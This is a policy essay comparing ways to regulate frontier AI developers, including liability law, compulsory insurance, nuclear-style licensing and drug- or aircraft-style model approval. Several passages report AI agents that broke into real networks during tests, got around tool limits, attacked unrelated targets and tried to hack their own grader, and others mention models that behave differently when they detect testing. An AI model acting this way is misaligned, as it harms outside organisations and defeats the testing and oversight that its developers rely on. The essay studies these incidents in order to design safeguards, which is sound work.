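The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, wants American states to go further. Its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, published in July 2026, is a bill written for any state legislature to adopt. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and companies that develop or control a "frontier AI model". The bill defines this as a model that can handle at least two kinds of mental work, such as language and planning, and could cause death or other serious harm if it ran without meaningful human control.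 The definition sets no minimum size, so read literally it might cover a small chatbot, since bad medical advice can kill.

Under the bill, a frontier model would be a product even if customers used it only over the internet, and its developer would be the manufacturer. Courts would treat harmful outputs as part of the product even if nobody foresaw them. The victim would still have to show a defect under the state's ordinary tests, but the court would also have to consider how well the developer tested the model, guarded it against misuse and enabled people to stop it. Developers would have to keep the relevant records for at least six years. If any were missing, the court could assume they would have hurt the developer's case.

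The developer couldn't defend itself by saying the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Following regulations or industry standards wouldn't be a complete defence. Contracts that make business customers cover the developer's liability would be void, and so would terms of service in which users give up their claims. Anyone in the supply chain whose conduct was a legal cause of the harm could have to pay the full amount, and could then seek contributions from the others.

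A developer could still blame someone who substantially altered its model, but it would have to prove both the alteration and its role in the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning wouldn't count, and neither would changes the developer should have known its release would make possible. This would burden companies that publish open weights, because it is well known that people can remove the safeguards from such models.

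*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers against them once a year. Participation would be voluntary. Certified developers would be immune from tort claims over harm caused by other people's misuse of their models, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. They would remain liable for harm from their own use of a model. If a private body proved too lax, the commission could revoke its licence and every developer it had certified would lose the protection, which would give developers a reason to avoid the most lenient body.

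Ball compares AI with the telephone and electricity. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and it would make little sense to hold a power company responsible for everything done with its electricity. Intelligence has even more uses, so almost any misuse of it could seem foreseeable in hindsight. Lawyers would also tend to sue the richest company involved, which might not be the one most at fault. Tort law is an expensive way to compensate victims, who by Ball's account receive roughly half of the money paid out, compared with about 85 percent under the federal programme for vaccine injuries.

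The telephone comparison is weaker for a hosted model. A phone company doesn't listen to its customers' calls, whereas a developer processes every request on its own computers and already refuses some. It can often prevent misuse more cheaply than anyone else. Kierans and colleagues instead compare developers to nuclear operators, who are liable for harm caused by outsiders if their own security was inadequate. The telephone comparison is stronger for open weights, since the developer can't watch what people do with them. Ball warns that any liability for these models would amount to strict liability, because a victim could always argue that keeping the weights private would have been safer.

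After an AI-assisted biological attack, the shield would bar victims' claims against the developer unless they could prove something worse than ordinary carelessness. Ball suggests an optional limit. Above $500 million in property damage, or some number of deaths, the developer would lose the immunity, or would keep only a presumption of reasonable care that victims could try to rebut. That would leave the largest disasters to ordinary liability, which is least effective at that scale.

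### When the damage is larger than the company

Shareholders can lose what they have invested, but they don't owe the rest of the company's debts. So if a disaster would cost more than the company is worth, the excess gives them no further reason to prevent it. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. The table assumes a one-in-a-thousand chance of the disaster each year and a court that always holds the company fully liable.

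| Company's value | Damage | Expected damage per year | Owners' expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| $50 billion | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $50 million |
| $850 billion | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $850 million |
| $850 billion | $10 trillion | $10 billion | $850 million |

Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million a year and halves the annual risk of a disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. If the disaster would cause $1 trillion in damage, the safeguard saves the public $500 million a year on average and is clearly worth buying. But the owners of a $50 billion company can lose no more than the company's value, so the safeguard saves them only $25 million a year and liability gives them no reason to buy it. The owners of an $850 billion company would save $425 million a year and would buy it. If the damage would be $10 trillion, they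 still wouldn't pay more than $425 million a year for a safeguard worth $5 billion a year to the public. The probability and the damage are invented, but $850 billion is realistic. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* puts OpenAI's value above that in 2026.

A company's high valuation does more to deter harm than to compensate victims. Much of a young AI company's value consists of expected profits, software and staff who can leave. If news of a catastrophe cut the company's value from $850 billion to $100 billion, the owners would lose $750 billion, but victims with $1 trillion in losses could recover at most $100 billion.

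In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considers whether the AI companies of 2025 could have paid a sudden bill for $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover for one firm. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could easily have paid. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't have, and OpenAI's ability to pay depended on whether its investors would have stayed. Trout concludes that company size isn't the main problem, because managers competing for customers worry more about falling behind than about a rare disaster. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. If Trout is right, the table overstates how careful liability would make companies, even the largest ones.

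### Insurance, punitive damages and the nuclear pool

Compulsory insurance could turn the remote threat of liability into a yearly premium. If insurers charged according to risk, companies would have a reason to reduce that risk now, and insurers could refuse cover to those that skipped basic precautions. Trout offers some evidence that this works, citing research on oil and gas drilling in which an insurance requirement improved results. The law would have to require insurance because firms won't buy cover for losses they would never have to pay.

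The insurance premium alone would add little incentive for the $50 billion company in the example. With $20 billion of insurance, $70 billion would be at stake instead of $50 billion, which is still only 7 percent of the damage. A fair premium for the extra cover would be $20 million a year, and the safeguard would cut it by $10 million a year. Any substantial benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections and conditions.

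Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, recommends requiring only the few developers at the frontier to carry insurance, with at least about $2 billion of cover each for specified catastrophes. Developers couldn't use insurance companies they owned, as the largest would otherwise do. Ordinary policies exclude many of these risks, and Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that cover much above $500 million wouldn't be available without intervention. Trout would therefore have the government push developers to form a shared, non-profit insurer, and threaten to make the insurance industry provide cover if the developers didn't. Such an insurer could also pay for safety research that no single developer would fund. Its main difficulty would be pricing the risk, since there have been no comparable losses.

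Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed making companies pay for catastrophes in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. The July 2026 hacking incident might be such a case. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) describes how an experimental OpenAI model got into several computer networks without permission, then hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, for days.

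In the example, liability doesn't cover $950 billion of the possible $1 trillion in damage, or $950 million a year on average. If a revealing near miss has a 10 percent chance of happening each year, punitive damages of $9.5 billion per incident would make up the difference. If the chance is only 1 percent, the award would have to be $95 billion, nearly twice what the company is worth. Nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth. The Constitution also limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court has said that they should rarely exceed nine times the victim's compensation, and in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it barred juries from using them to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit. An award based on harm from a catastrophe that hasn't happened would be hard to fit within those limits.

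The American nuclear industry has a pool that pays for large accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, each plant must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, whoever was at fault. Together these payments can total about $16 billion, after which the industry's liability ends and any further compensation is up to Congress. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan led to compensation payments of several times that amount.

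The nuclear industry's insurance pool helps victims collect quickly, but a similar pool for AI could weaken deterrence. Suppose five developers, each worth $50 billion, agree to pay up to $10 billion apiece after any catastrophe, and the law caps their liability there. Victims of a $1 trillion disaster would have $50 billion to share, however little the developer responsible was worth afterwards. But that developer would lose $10 billion instead of everything, so its expected loss from its own accidents would fall from $50 million a year to $10 million. Its rivals would have a strong reason to monitor it, which might restore some of the lost deterrence. Nuclear operators have shared safety lessons through an industry body since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, but they compete much less fiercely than AI developers do. The nuclear system also relies on licensing, rather than the pool,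 to prevent accidents. Operators must have the insurance to hold a federal licence, and inspectors visit licensed plants before anything has gone wrong.

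## Licensing the developer like a hazardous plant

Besides carrying insurance, a nuclear operator must argue in writing that its reactor will be safe before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal licensing agency, lets it load fuel. The NRC also keeps inspectors at the site for as long as the plant runs. American process-safety rules for chemical plants are lighter. Owners must analyze what could go wrong, but they don't have to wait for an official to approve the analysis. Lawmakers could apply either approach to AI developers, and the law would then regulate the laboratory, including models the company never sells.

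### What a reactor has to go through

According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2024), a group that supports new reactors, an applicant must give the NRC "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" for workers, the public and the environment. The applicant makes most of its case in a safety analysis report. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* says this report describes the design and the site, analyzes hypothetical accidents, and explains which features would prevent them or limit the damage. NRC staff check the report against the regulations. They look at local earthquakes, the number of people nearby, the emergency plans, and whether the company has the technical skill to run the plant. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts, then reviews the application.

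Regulations specify some of the hypothetical accidents in detail. In the best-known one, the applicant must assume that the largest cooling pipe breaks completely, that the plant loses power from the grid, and that one piece of safety equipment also fails. The applicant must then show by calculation that the metal around the fuel stays below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. Engineers chose this accident because a plant that survives it should survive many smaller ones, not because they expect exactly this to happen.

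Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely a serious accident is. They list the events that could start an accident and multiply the chance of each by the chance that all the safeguards against it fail. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and each of two backup pumps fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in 10,000 breaks, and the fuel melts once in 10 million years. Now suppose that 5 percent of pump failures have a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flooded room. Both then fail about once in 1,700 breaks, which makes a meltdown about six times as likely. Much of the work is finding these shared causes. The NRC's goal is less than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

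Congress also requires a public hearing before construction. Third Way, a think tank, notes that by the time of the hearing, NRC staff have finished their safety and environmental reviews and recommended a decision. Members of the public can submit statements or ask to join as full parties. In February 2012, the commissioners voted 4–1 to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted against because the licence didn't bind the company to make the changes that the Fukushima accident had prompted.

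The company had submitted the Vogtle application almost four years earlier, in March 2008, and the reactor's designer had first submitted the design in 2002. Even with the licence, the company had to complete nearly 400 inspections and tests named in it before it could start the reactors, and the NRC didn't let it load fuel into the first of the two until August 2022.

The best public figure for cost comes from NuScale, a designer of small reactors, which says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on the application to certify its first design. The application was about 12,000 pages long, and NRC staff reviewed it for three and a half years. The certification became final in early 2023, six years after NuScale applied. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

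### Inspectors and the power to stop

The licence comes with operating rules, which the NRC calls technical specifications, that set safety limits, required tests, and the conditions under which the plant may keep running. If one of a plant's emergency diesel generators breaks down, for example, the operator typically has 72 hours to repair it before it must begin shutting the reactor down. To enforce this, the NRC doesn't have to show that an accident is likely, or even that the broken generator matters that week.

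At least two federal resident inspectors normally work at each plant, where they can walk into the control room, read the maintenance records and sit in on meetings. The NRC moves them on after some years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. Their reports can lead to fines or a shutdown order. In 1987 the agency closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, although nothing had gone wrong with the reactor.

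Inspectors stationed at a plant can still miss serious damage, as they did at Davis-Besse in Ohio. In 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks there and drafted an order to shut the plant, but then let the company run it until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

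### Lighter rules for chemical sites

Two American agencies regulate the risk of a major chemical accident, and each agency's rules apply when a site holds enough of a listed substance. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process-safety rules, which protect workers, apply to a site with 1,500 pounds of chlorine, for example. The owner must have a team analyze what could go wrong and repeat the analysis every five years. The owner must also review the hazards of any significant change before making it, and investigate near misses that could have been catastrophic.

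The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates plants to protect their neighbors, and its rules cover sites with more than 2,500 pounds of chlorine. About 12,000 sites must file a risk management plan, including a worst case that the regulations define. For a toxic gas, the owner assumes that the largest tank empties within ten minutes in light wind and calculates how far the cloud would travel. The owner doesn't have to estimate how likely this is. The EPA can inspect the site and impose penalties, but it doesn't approve the plan before work starts.

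The European Union goes further in its Seveso Directive, named after an Italian town where a chemical plant released a cloud of dioxin in 1976. A site with 10 tonnes of chlorine must have a policy for preventing major accidents. At 25 tonnes it must also write a safety report showing that it has identified the possible accidents and taken the measures needed to prevent them. National authorities review the report and give the operator their conclusions, before start-up if the site is new. They must forbid operation if the measures are "seriously deficient", and they normally inspect the larger sites every year. This is close to licensing, except that a site can run unless officials find something badly wrong.

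A list of substances is easy to apply, but it only covers the dangers on it. In 2013 a fire at a fertilizer business in West, Texas, set off ammonium nitrate, and the explosion killed 15 people. The business had filed a plan with the EPA for ammonia, a different chemical, but ammonium nitrate wasn't on the list.

### Danger before any sale

Product law and most liability law take effect once a product reaches somebody. The case for licensing an AI laboratory like a hazardous plant is that a model can do great damage before then, in at least three ways.

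Someone who stole a model's weights would escape the developer's controls, as anyone who downloads an open-weight model does. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, postponed training its next model from November to January, partly to improve the security of its weights. Recalls and lawsuits can't do much about theft, but nuclear regulation addresses it directly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stages mock attacks on each plant, normally every three years, to see whether the guards can stop them.

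The company's own use of a model is also a source of danger, as several incidents in 2026 showed. In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. One was a research model that the company never meant to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models were supposed to attack practice targets, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI reported that its own models had got into Hugging Face's systems.

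Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, adds milder cases from the company's testing and everyday work. Claude exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached restricted data, and got around the limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and judged that the incidents it had identified so far had "minimal real-world impact". Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations.

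The third danger lies in training, because developers increasingly use their models to build the next ones. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that this has sped up progress since the summer, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

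That forecast is one executive's judgment, and none of the incidents came close to it. They are better evidence of where the danger is than of how large it might become. All happened in testing or internal use, where a consumer-safety agency would normally have no reason to look. Several had ordinary causes, such as a wrongly connected network, that an inspector with a checklist could have found.

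David Robinson made much the same point when he resigned from OpenAI at the start of October. He had led transparency work on its safety team and the drafting of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his view that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", an approach he thinks no longer works. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that he argued in an essay for *The Atlantic* that leading labs should operate like the aviation or nuclear industries, with redundant safeguards, so that an inevitable human mistake doesn't "open a door to disaster". He was describing how labs should be run rather than calling for a nuclear-style licence, although a licence is the usual way to make companies run plants like that. OpenAI replied that it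 was tightening security in its research and testing systems and working more with outside testers.

### A reactor licence applied to a lab

Most steps in the nuclear process have a plausible counterpart at an AI company, and developers already do some of them voluntarily.

| Nuclear step | What a licensed AI developer would do | Nearest thing developers do now |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Apply before training, or using internally, a model above a set level | Decide for themselves when to start |
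| Safety analysis report | Explain how it secures the weights, tests the model, limits its access and would stop it | Publish risk reports; Anthropic does so every three to six months |
| Hypothetical accidents | Show that its safeguards would withstand a fixed list of events, such as theft by a foreign state | Choose which dangers to test for |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | Estimate how often each safeguard fails, and which would fail together | Search the logs for incidents afterwards |
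| Public hearing | Answer outsiders' questions, with secrets kept for closed sessions | Publish reports with parts removed |
| Operating conditions | Stop its agents within a set time if monitoring breaks down | Write their own rules, and change them when they like |
| Resident inspectors | Give officials free access to staff, records and systems | Invite outside evaluators in |
| Order to shut down | Stop training, internal use or release when told to | Pause when they see fit |

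The hypothetical accidents look the easiest to copy, because the regulator can specify a scenario without knowing its probability, as the EPA does with its ten-minute chlorine leak. For example, an agent might start attacking other computers during a test while one layer of protection is down. The developer would have to show that the remaining layers would stop it and that somebody would notice within minutes.

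Reactor operators also periodically test the outermost layer, the sealed containment building around the reactor, by pumping in air and measuring how much leaks out. A lab could similarly try to reach the internet from inside the test environment before every risky test. In July, that would probably have revealed the connection Anthropic had missed.

The probabilities are much harder to estimate. If each of the three July break-ins came from a single run, the rate would be about one in 47,000 runs. But runs without an internet connection couldn't have broken into anything outside, so the rate among connected runs could be far higher. The figure is also a weak guide to the next model, which will be more capable.

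Looking for shared causes of failure might still be worthwhile without good numbers. If a company uses one copy of a model to write code and another to check it, both may miss the same errors, just as one flood can disable two pumps in the same room. A risk assessment that multiplied the copies' error rates would then make the arrangement look far safer than it is.

Developers' voluntary pauses show that they can stop work when they want to. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic temporarily halted some training and cybersecurity tests. OpenAI has also paused some model work. Constantin reports that around the beginning of October OpenAI shelved the launch of a model that had failed its safety tests. In each case the company chose the test and decided whether to act on the result. A regulator's order would matter most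 when the company wanted to continue.

### Amodei's five principles

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, sets out five principles for a federal law on frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or private bodies they license, would test the models for dangers involving biology, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions so that they aren't arbitrary or secret.

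Under the remaining principles, every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. A "speed limit" would prevent models from improving themselves without people involved. Amodei suggests a waiting period before a company could use a much stronger model to help develop later ones, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own. Finally, the law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry. Amodei rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

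The first three principles resemble parts of a nuclear licence. They extend Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June framework that centred on published risk reports and independent evaluation. The important addition is control over training and internal use. But the plan as described is closer to the Seveso rules than to a reactor licence. A company would file an assessment and take the tests, and the government would step in if it found the risk unacceptable, whereas an NRC applicant must satisfy the agency before proceeding.

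The speed limit roughly parallels the way operators start a new reactor, raising the power in stages and running tests at each level before going higher. A waiting period would similarly give people time to study a new model before it gained influence over its successors. It's harder to find a nuclear precedent for the last principle. Limiting the pace of a whole industry is more like setting a fishing quota than issuing a safety licence, and the NRC, which decides whether each plant is safe, has no mandate to slow the industry down.

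#### Embedded evaluators and resident inspectors

Embedded evaluators are the part of the plan that has progressed furthest. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting evaluators from groups such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and they had started work by late November. Their role is to check that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess whether training produces models that behave as intended. Resident inspectors do similar work in power stations, but the precedent Amodei cites is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

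NRC inspectors and embedded evaluators differ most in authority. Inspectors enforce a legally binding licence that sets deadlines, in hours, for problems such as a broken generator. Evaluators currently compare a company's conduct with its own promises, which it can rewrite. Inspectors also work for the government, and a plant cannot legally turn them away, while evaluators need the company's permission to be there. Amodei's proposed law would require all frontier companies to admit evaluators, but someone would still have to decide what standards they enforce and who acts on their reports.

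Evaluators might have better access than inspectors. Someone with an employee's view of a lab's messages, code and test results could learn about a problem as early as the staff do. But access helps little if a person doesn't know where to look. The Davis-Besse inspectors could go anywhere in their plant and still missed the hole. An AI lab may have thousands of experiments running at once. Two evaluators could read only a small fraction of the results and would probably need AI tools to sort them, perhaps built by the company they were checking.

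The Trump administration prefers voluntary arrangements. Japan Today reports that after a White House meeting in the autumn, company leaders committed to internal controls and outside analysts instead of government rules. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj sees promise in self-regulation modeled on the nuclear industry, because the companies are "hostages of one another", each exposed to the others' recklessness. But the industry body that nuclear operators formed after Three Mile Island could rely on the NRC to deal with a plant that ignored it, and AI companies have no such regulator behind them. Amodei himself says that one defecting company would be enough to put the public at risk.

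### The dispute over the analogy

Critics of nuclear-style licensing can point to several differences between reactors and AI models, beginning with the known physics of reactors. Engineers can calculate how hot the fuel will get after a pipe breaks because they have measured the relevant processes for decades. Nobody can calculate what a new model will do with a new tool, so developers have to test it. Inspecting a pump doesn't change how it works, but Robinson warns that tests of models are becoming less reliable because models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently in real use.

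Reactors also change slowly. All the large commercial reactors in the United States are cooled by ordinary water and belong to two basic types, so a lesson learned at one plant often applies at dozens of others. An initial licence lasts up to 40 years, about ten times as long as Vogtle's four-year review. A leading AI model may be out of date within a year, so even an 18-month review could finish after the model had become outdated.

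A nuclear plant operator can alter the plant without NRC approval if an evaluation shows that the change stays within what the NRC has already reviewed. It must apply for a license amendment if the change would more than minimally raise the risk. A licensed AI developer could similarly train routine models without seeking approval for each one. But a frontier model is valuable mainly because it can do things that earlier models couldn't, so the most important models would usually fall outside the approved limits, and the developer would have to wait for approval.

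An AI developer's licence would have to apply to the company and the computers it controls, rather than to a single site. A reactor can't move, and nuclear plants keep exact inventories of their fuel, but a model's weights fit on a few hard drives and can be stolen by copying, which leaves nothing missing when the company checks. A developer may also train in rented data centres in several states or countries.

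David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects to the delay. Fortune (2026) reports that in August he dismissed an AI regulator as "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences, and predicted long queues of models. Fortune replied in its headline that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Nuclear power is a weak example of this, since only three new power reactors have started up in the United States since 2000. Licensing wasn't the only reason, though. The Vogtle plant was finished about seven years late and at more than twice its original budget, and most of the delay came after the company had its licence. Still, aviation would be a better example of an industry that grew under strict rules.

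Supporters of licensing can concede most of this and reply that they only want to borrow the procedure. A company would list what could go wrong, outsiders would challenge that list, inspectors would watch the work, and someone would have the power to stop it. None of these steps depends on knowing the physics. The history of nuclear power supports this reply more than its critics allow. A 1957 government study estimated that a very bad reactor accident could kill 3,400 people, but said that nobody knew exactly how unlikely one was. The government licensed the first commercial plants anyway, and the first full probabilistic assessment didn't appear until 1975, when dozens of reactors were already running.

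The 1975 Reactor Safety Study was useful even though its numbers were shaky. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979, partly because the study had understated the uncertainty. But the study also found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the giant pipe break that dominated the regulations. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, operators misread what was happening, and about half the core melted. An AI developer that searched its systems in the same way might find likely causes of failure even if it never arrived at a believable probability.

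The comparison with the 1950s has a limit, however. Regulators who couldn't predict an accident could still require a reactor to be far from a city and inside a thick shell, which protected against causes nobody had thought of. The nearest equivalent for AI is to isolate a model from outside networks. That is practical for dangerous tests, but a completely isolated model is otherwise of little use, and a developer who wants it to write code and run experiments has to give it access to computers.

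The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a research institute, anticipated some of these difficulties. It expected early AI risk practices to be poorly justified and to need frequent revision, and suggested judging companies by how often they revised them and whether they resolved the open questions. This is good advice for anyone drafting licence conditions, and it rules out copying the limits that nuclear law puts on changing certified designs. Once the NRC has certified a reactor design, the agency can change that design only to restore compliance with the original rules or to ensure adequate protection. These limits give reactor builders welcome certainty, but similar limits for AI could lock in requirements based on a single year's guesses.

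Another objection is that Amodei's proposals are too weak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan, including Amodei's insistence that complying with the law shouldn't shield a company from lawsuits. But he doubts the plan's premise that careful work and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, and he calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a lab could follow every step of the procedure and still not know how to control what it was building.

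Borrowing only the procedure leaves open what should happen to that lab. Under the NRC's standard, the lab would get no licence because it couldn't give reasonable assurance of adequate protection, and today that requirement might stop every frontier developer. Under the Seveso standard, it could continue unless officials found its precautions seriously deficient, which would be hard to show if they understood the model no better than the company did.

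## Approving each model before it is sold

Many people use medicines and aircraft, as they do toasters, but a government agency must approve each medicine or aircraft design before the first sale. Under a similar system for AI, the government would mostly leave laboratories alone and decide whether each model could be released. Several people proposed something like this in 2026, comparing AI models to the drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves or the aircraft that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies. The two agencies work quite differently, which matters for AI models because they change every few weeks.

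### How a drug gets to market

Before testing a new drug on people, a company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and its plan for the trials, and the agency has 30 days to object. Phase I trials check for basic toxicity, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase II trials give the drug to up to a few hundred patients to find a dose and look for signs of benefit. Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in as many as several thousand patients. The company then files a very large application with the results and manufacturing details. The FDA approves the drug if there is substantial evidence that it works for the stated use and if its benefits outweigh its risks.

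The FDA's own review usually takes about a year or less. Most of the time and money goes into the trials, as Carpenter and Ezell point out in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, has written a history of the FDA.

Even large trials miss rare side effects. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has only a 26 percent chance of including at least one case, but a million users should produce about 100. So the FDA keeps monitoring drugs once they are on sale. Manufacturers must pass on reports of harm, and the agency can require more trials, stronger warnings or the drug's removal. In 2004, after Merck had sold its painkiller Vioxx for five years, a trial showed that long-term use roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and the company withdrew it. This follow-up is a weak part of the system. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study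 of new drugs approved by the FDA in 2008, which found that five years later companies had met only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research.

### How an aircraft gets to market

An aircraft maker needs a type certificate for the design, a production certificate for the factory that will build it, and an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft. The FAA and the company first settle which regulations apply, and the FAA writes special conditions for features that the regulations didn't anticipate. Similar flexibility would have helped General Motors when the brake-pedal rule held up its self-driving car. The company then shows that it meets each requirement through calculations, ground tests and flights. For large airliners, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and catastrophic combinations of failures should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours.

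Castro writes in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, a commentary for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, that the FAA's safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. After approval, airlines and manufacturers must report serious faults, and the FAA can order repairs to every aircraft of a type or ground them all.

The Boeing 737 MAX got through this process with a fatal flaw. The FAA approved it in 2017 by amending the 1967 certificate of the first 737. The new version had software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing's analysis hadn't rated a malfunction of this software as catastrophic, and Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorized to act on its behalf did much of the checking. After a MAX crashed in October 2018, the FAA estimated that about 15 more would crash over the life of the fleet without a fix,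 but it let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on one. A second crash in March 2019 brought the deaths to 346. China and the European Union stopped the MAX from flying, and then the FAA grounded it for 20 months.

### Why the drug model fits AI badly

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. The regulator makes a company run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. The veto gives the company a reason to test properly. It also gives drug companies a long-term reason to stay on good terms with the agency, because they earn most from their newest products and will need its approval for the next one. AI developers would have at least as much reason to do so, since they release models far more often.

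The first difficulty is defining the product. Every tablet of a drug contains the same molecule, so the FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients. Evidence about one version of an AI model may be a poor guide to the next, because fine-tuning can change the model and the software around it can give it new abilities even when its weights stay the same. A company that builds the model into its own product may also add or remove safeguards, often without knowing enough about the model to test the result.

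Ignorance about the harms is harder to fix. Sometimes people can list the possible harms but can't assign probabilities to them, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, and sometimes they can't even list them all. Drug regulators mostly know which harms to look for. Liver damage, for example, has standard measurements backed by decades of statistics. An AI tester can check only for dangers somebody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the financial stress tests before 2008, none of which assumed a severe enough fall in house prices. A trial of 3,000 users also can't reveal how often a model would help start an epidemic.

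Harm from an unapproved model may also cross borders, as an epidemic or a computer worm would. A drug's side effects, by contrast, usually stay with the person who took it, so strict rules in one country protect its patients even if its neighbors' rules are lax. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common international rules matter much more for AI than for medicines. They are more hopeful about detecting secret development, at least of the largest models, because training them uses so much computing power that the companies supplying it could notice.

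They were writing in 2024, and the evidence has since moved in both directions. Developers now publish far more about their tests, and outside evaluators have more practice. But models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, as David Robinson warned when he left OpenAI, which is a problem that liver tests in drug trials don't have.

Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval, but they suggest starting with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, and learning from them, because American drug law developed that way. From 1906 the federal government could inspect medicines and remove bad ones from sale, roughly what the CPSC does with household goods. In 1937 a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a drug, but they could start selling it after 60 days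 if the FDA didn't object. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly abroad, Congress made companies wait for approval and prove that their drugs worked.

AI regulators could also borrow the surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about. Cancer researchers, for example, may measure whether a drug shrinks tumors instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. For AI, the surrogate might be how well a model guides novices through harmless laboratory steps that resemble dangerous ones. Surrogates can mislead, since some drugs shrink tumors without lengthening lives, but regulators could use them without waiting for a catastrophe.

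Historically, Congress acted after disasters that killed or injured hundreds or thousands of people, and the country could recover and learn from them. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI risks might create conditions that are hard to escape, which is an argument for being strict sooner.

### The calls for approval in 2026

Anthropic had disclosed that its Mythos model was very good at finding weaknesses in computer networks, and had limited access to a handful of large companies. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order under which models that create such vulnerabilities would have to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether testing would be compulsory.

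The proposal to require approval of each model before sale was not adopted. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes resistance from the technology industry and from others in the White House. eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* reports that a later draft gave officials 90 days to review new models before release, but that Trump abandoned the signing hours beforehand, after David Sacks warned him that it would slow innovation. Newsday reported that the order he eventually signed, on 2 June, lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month if the developer agrees.

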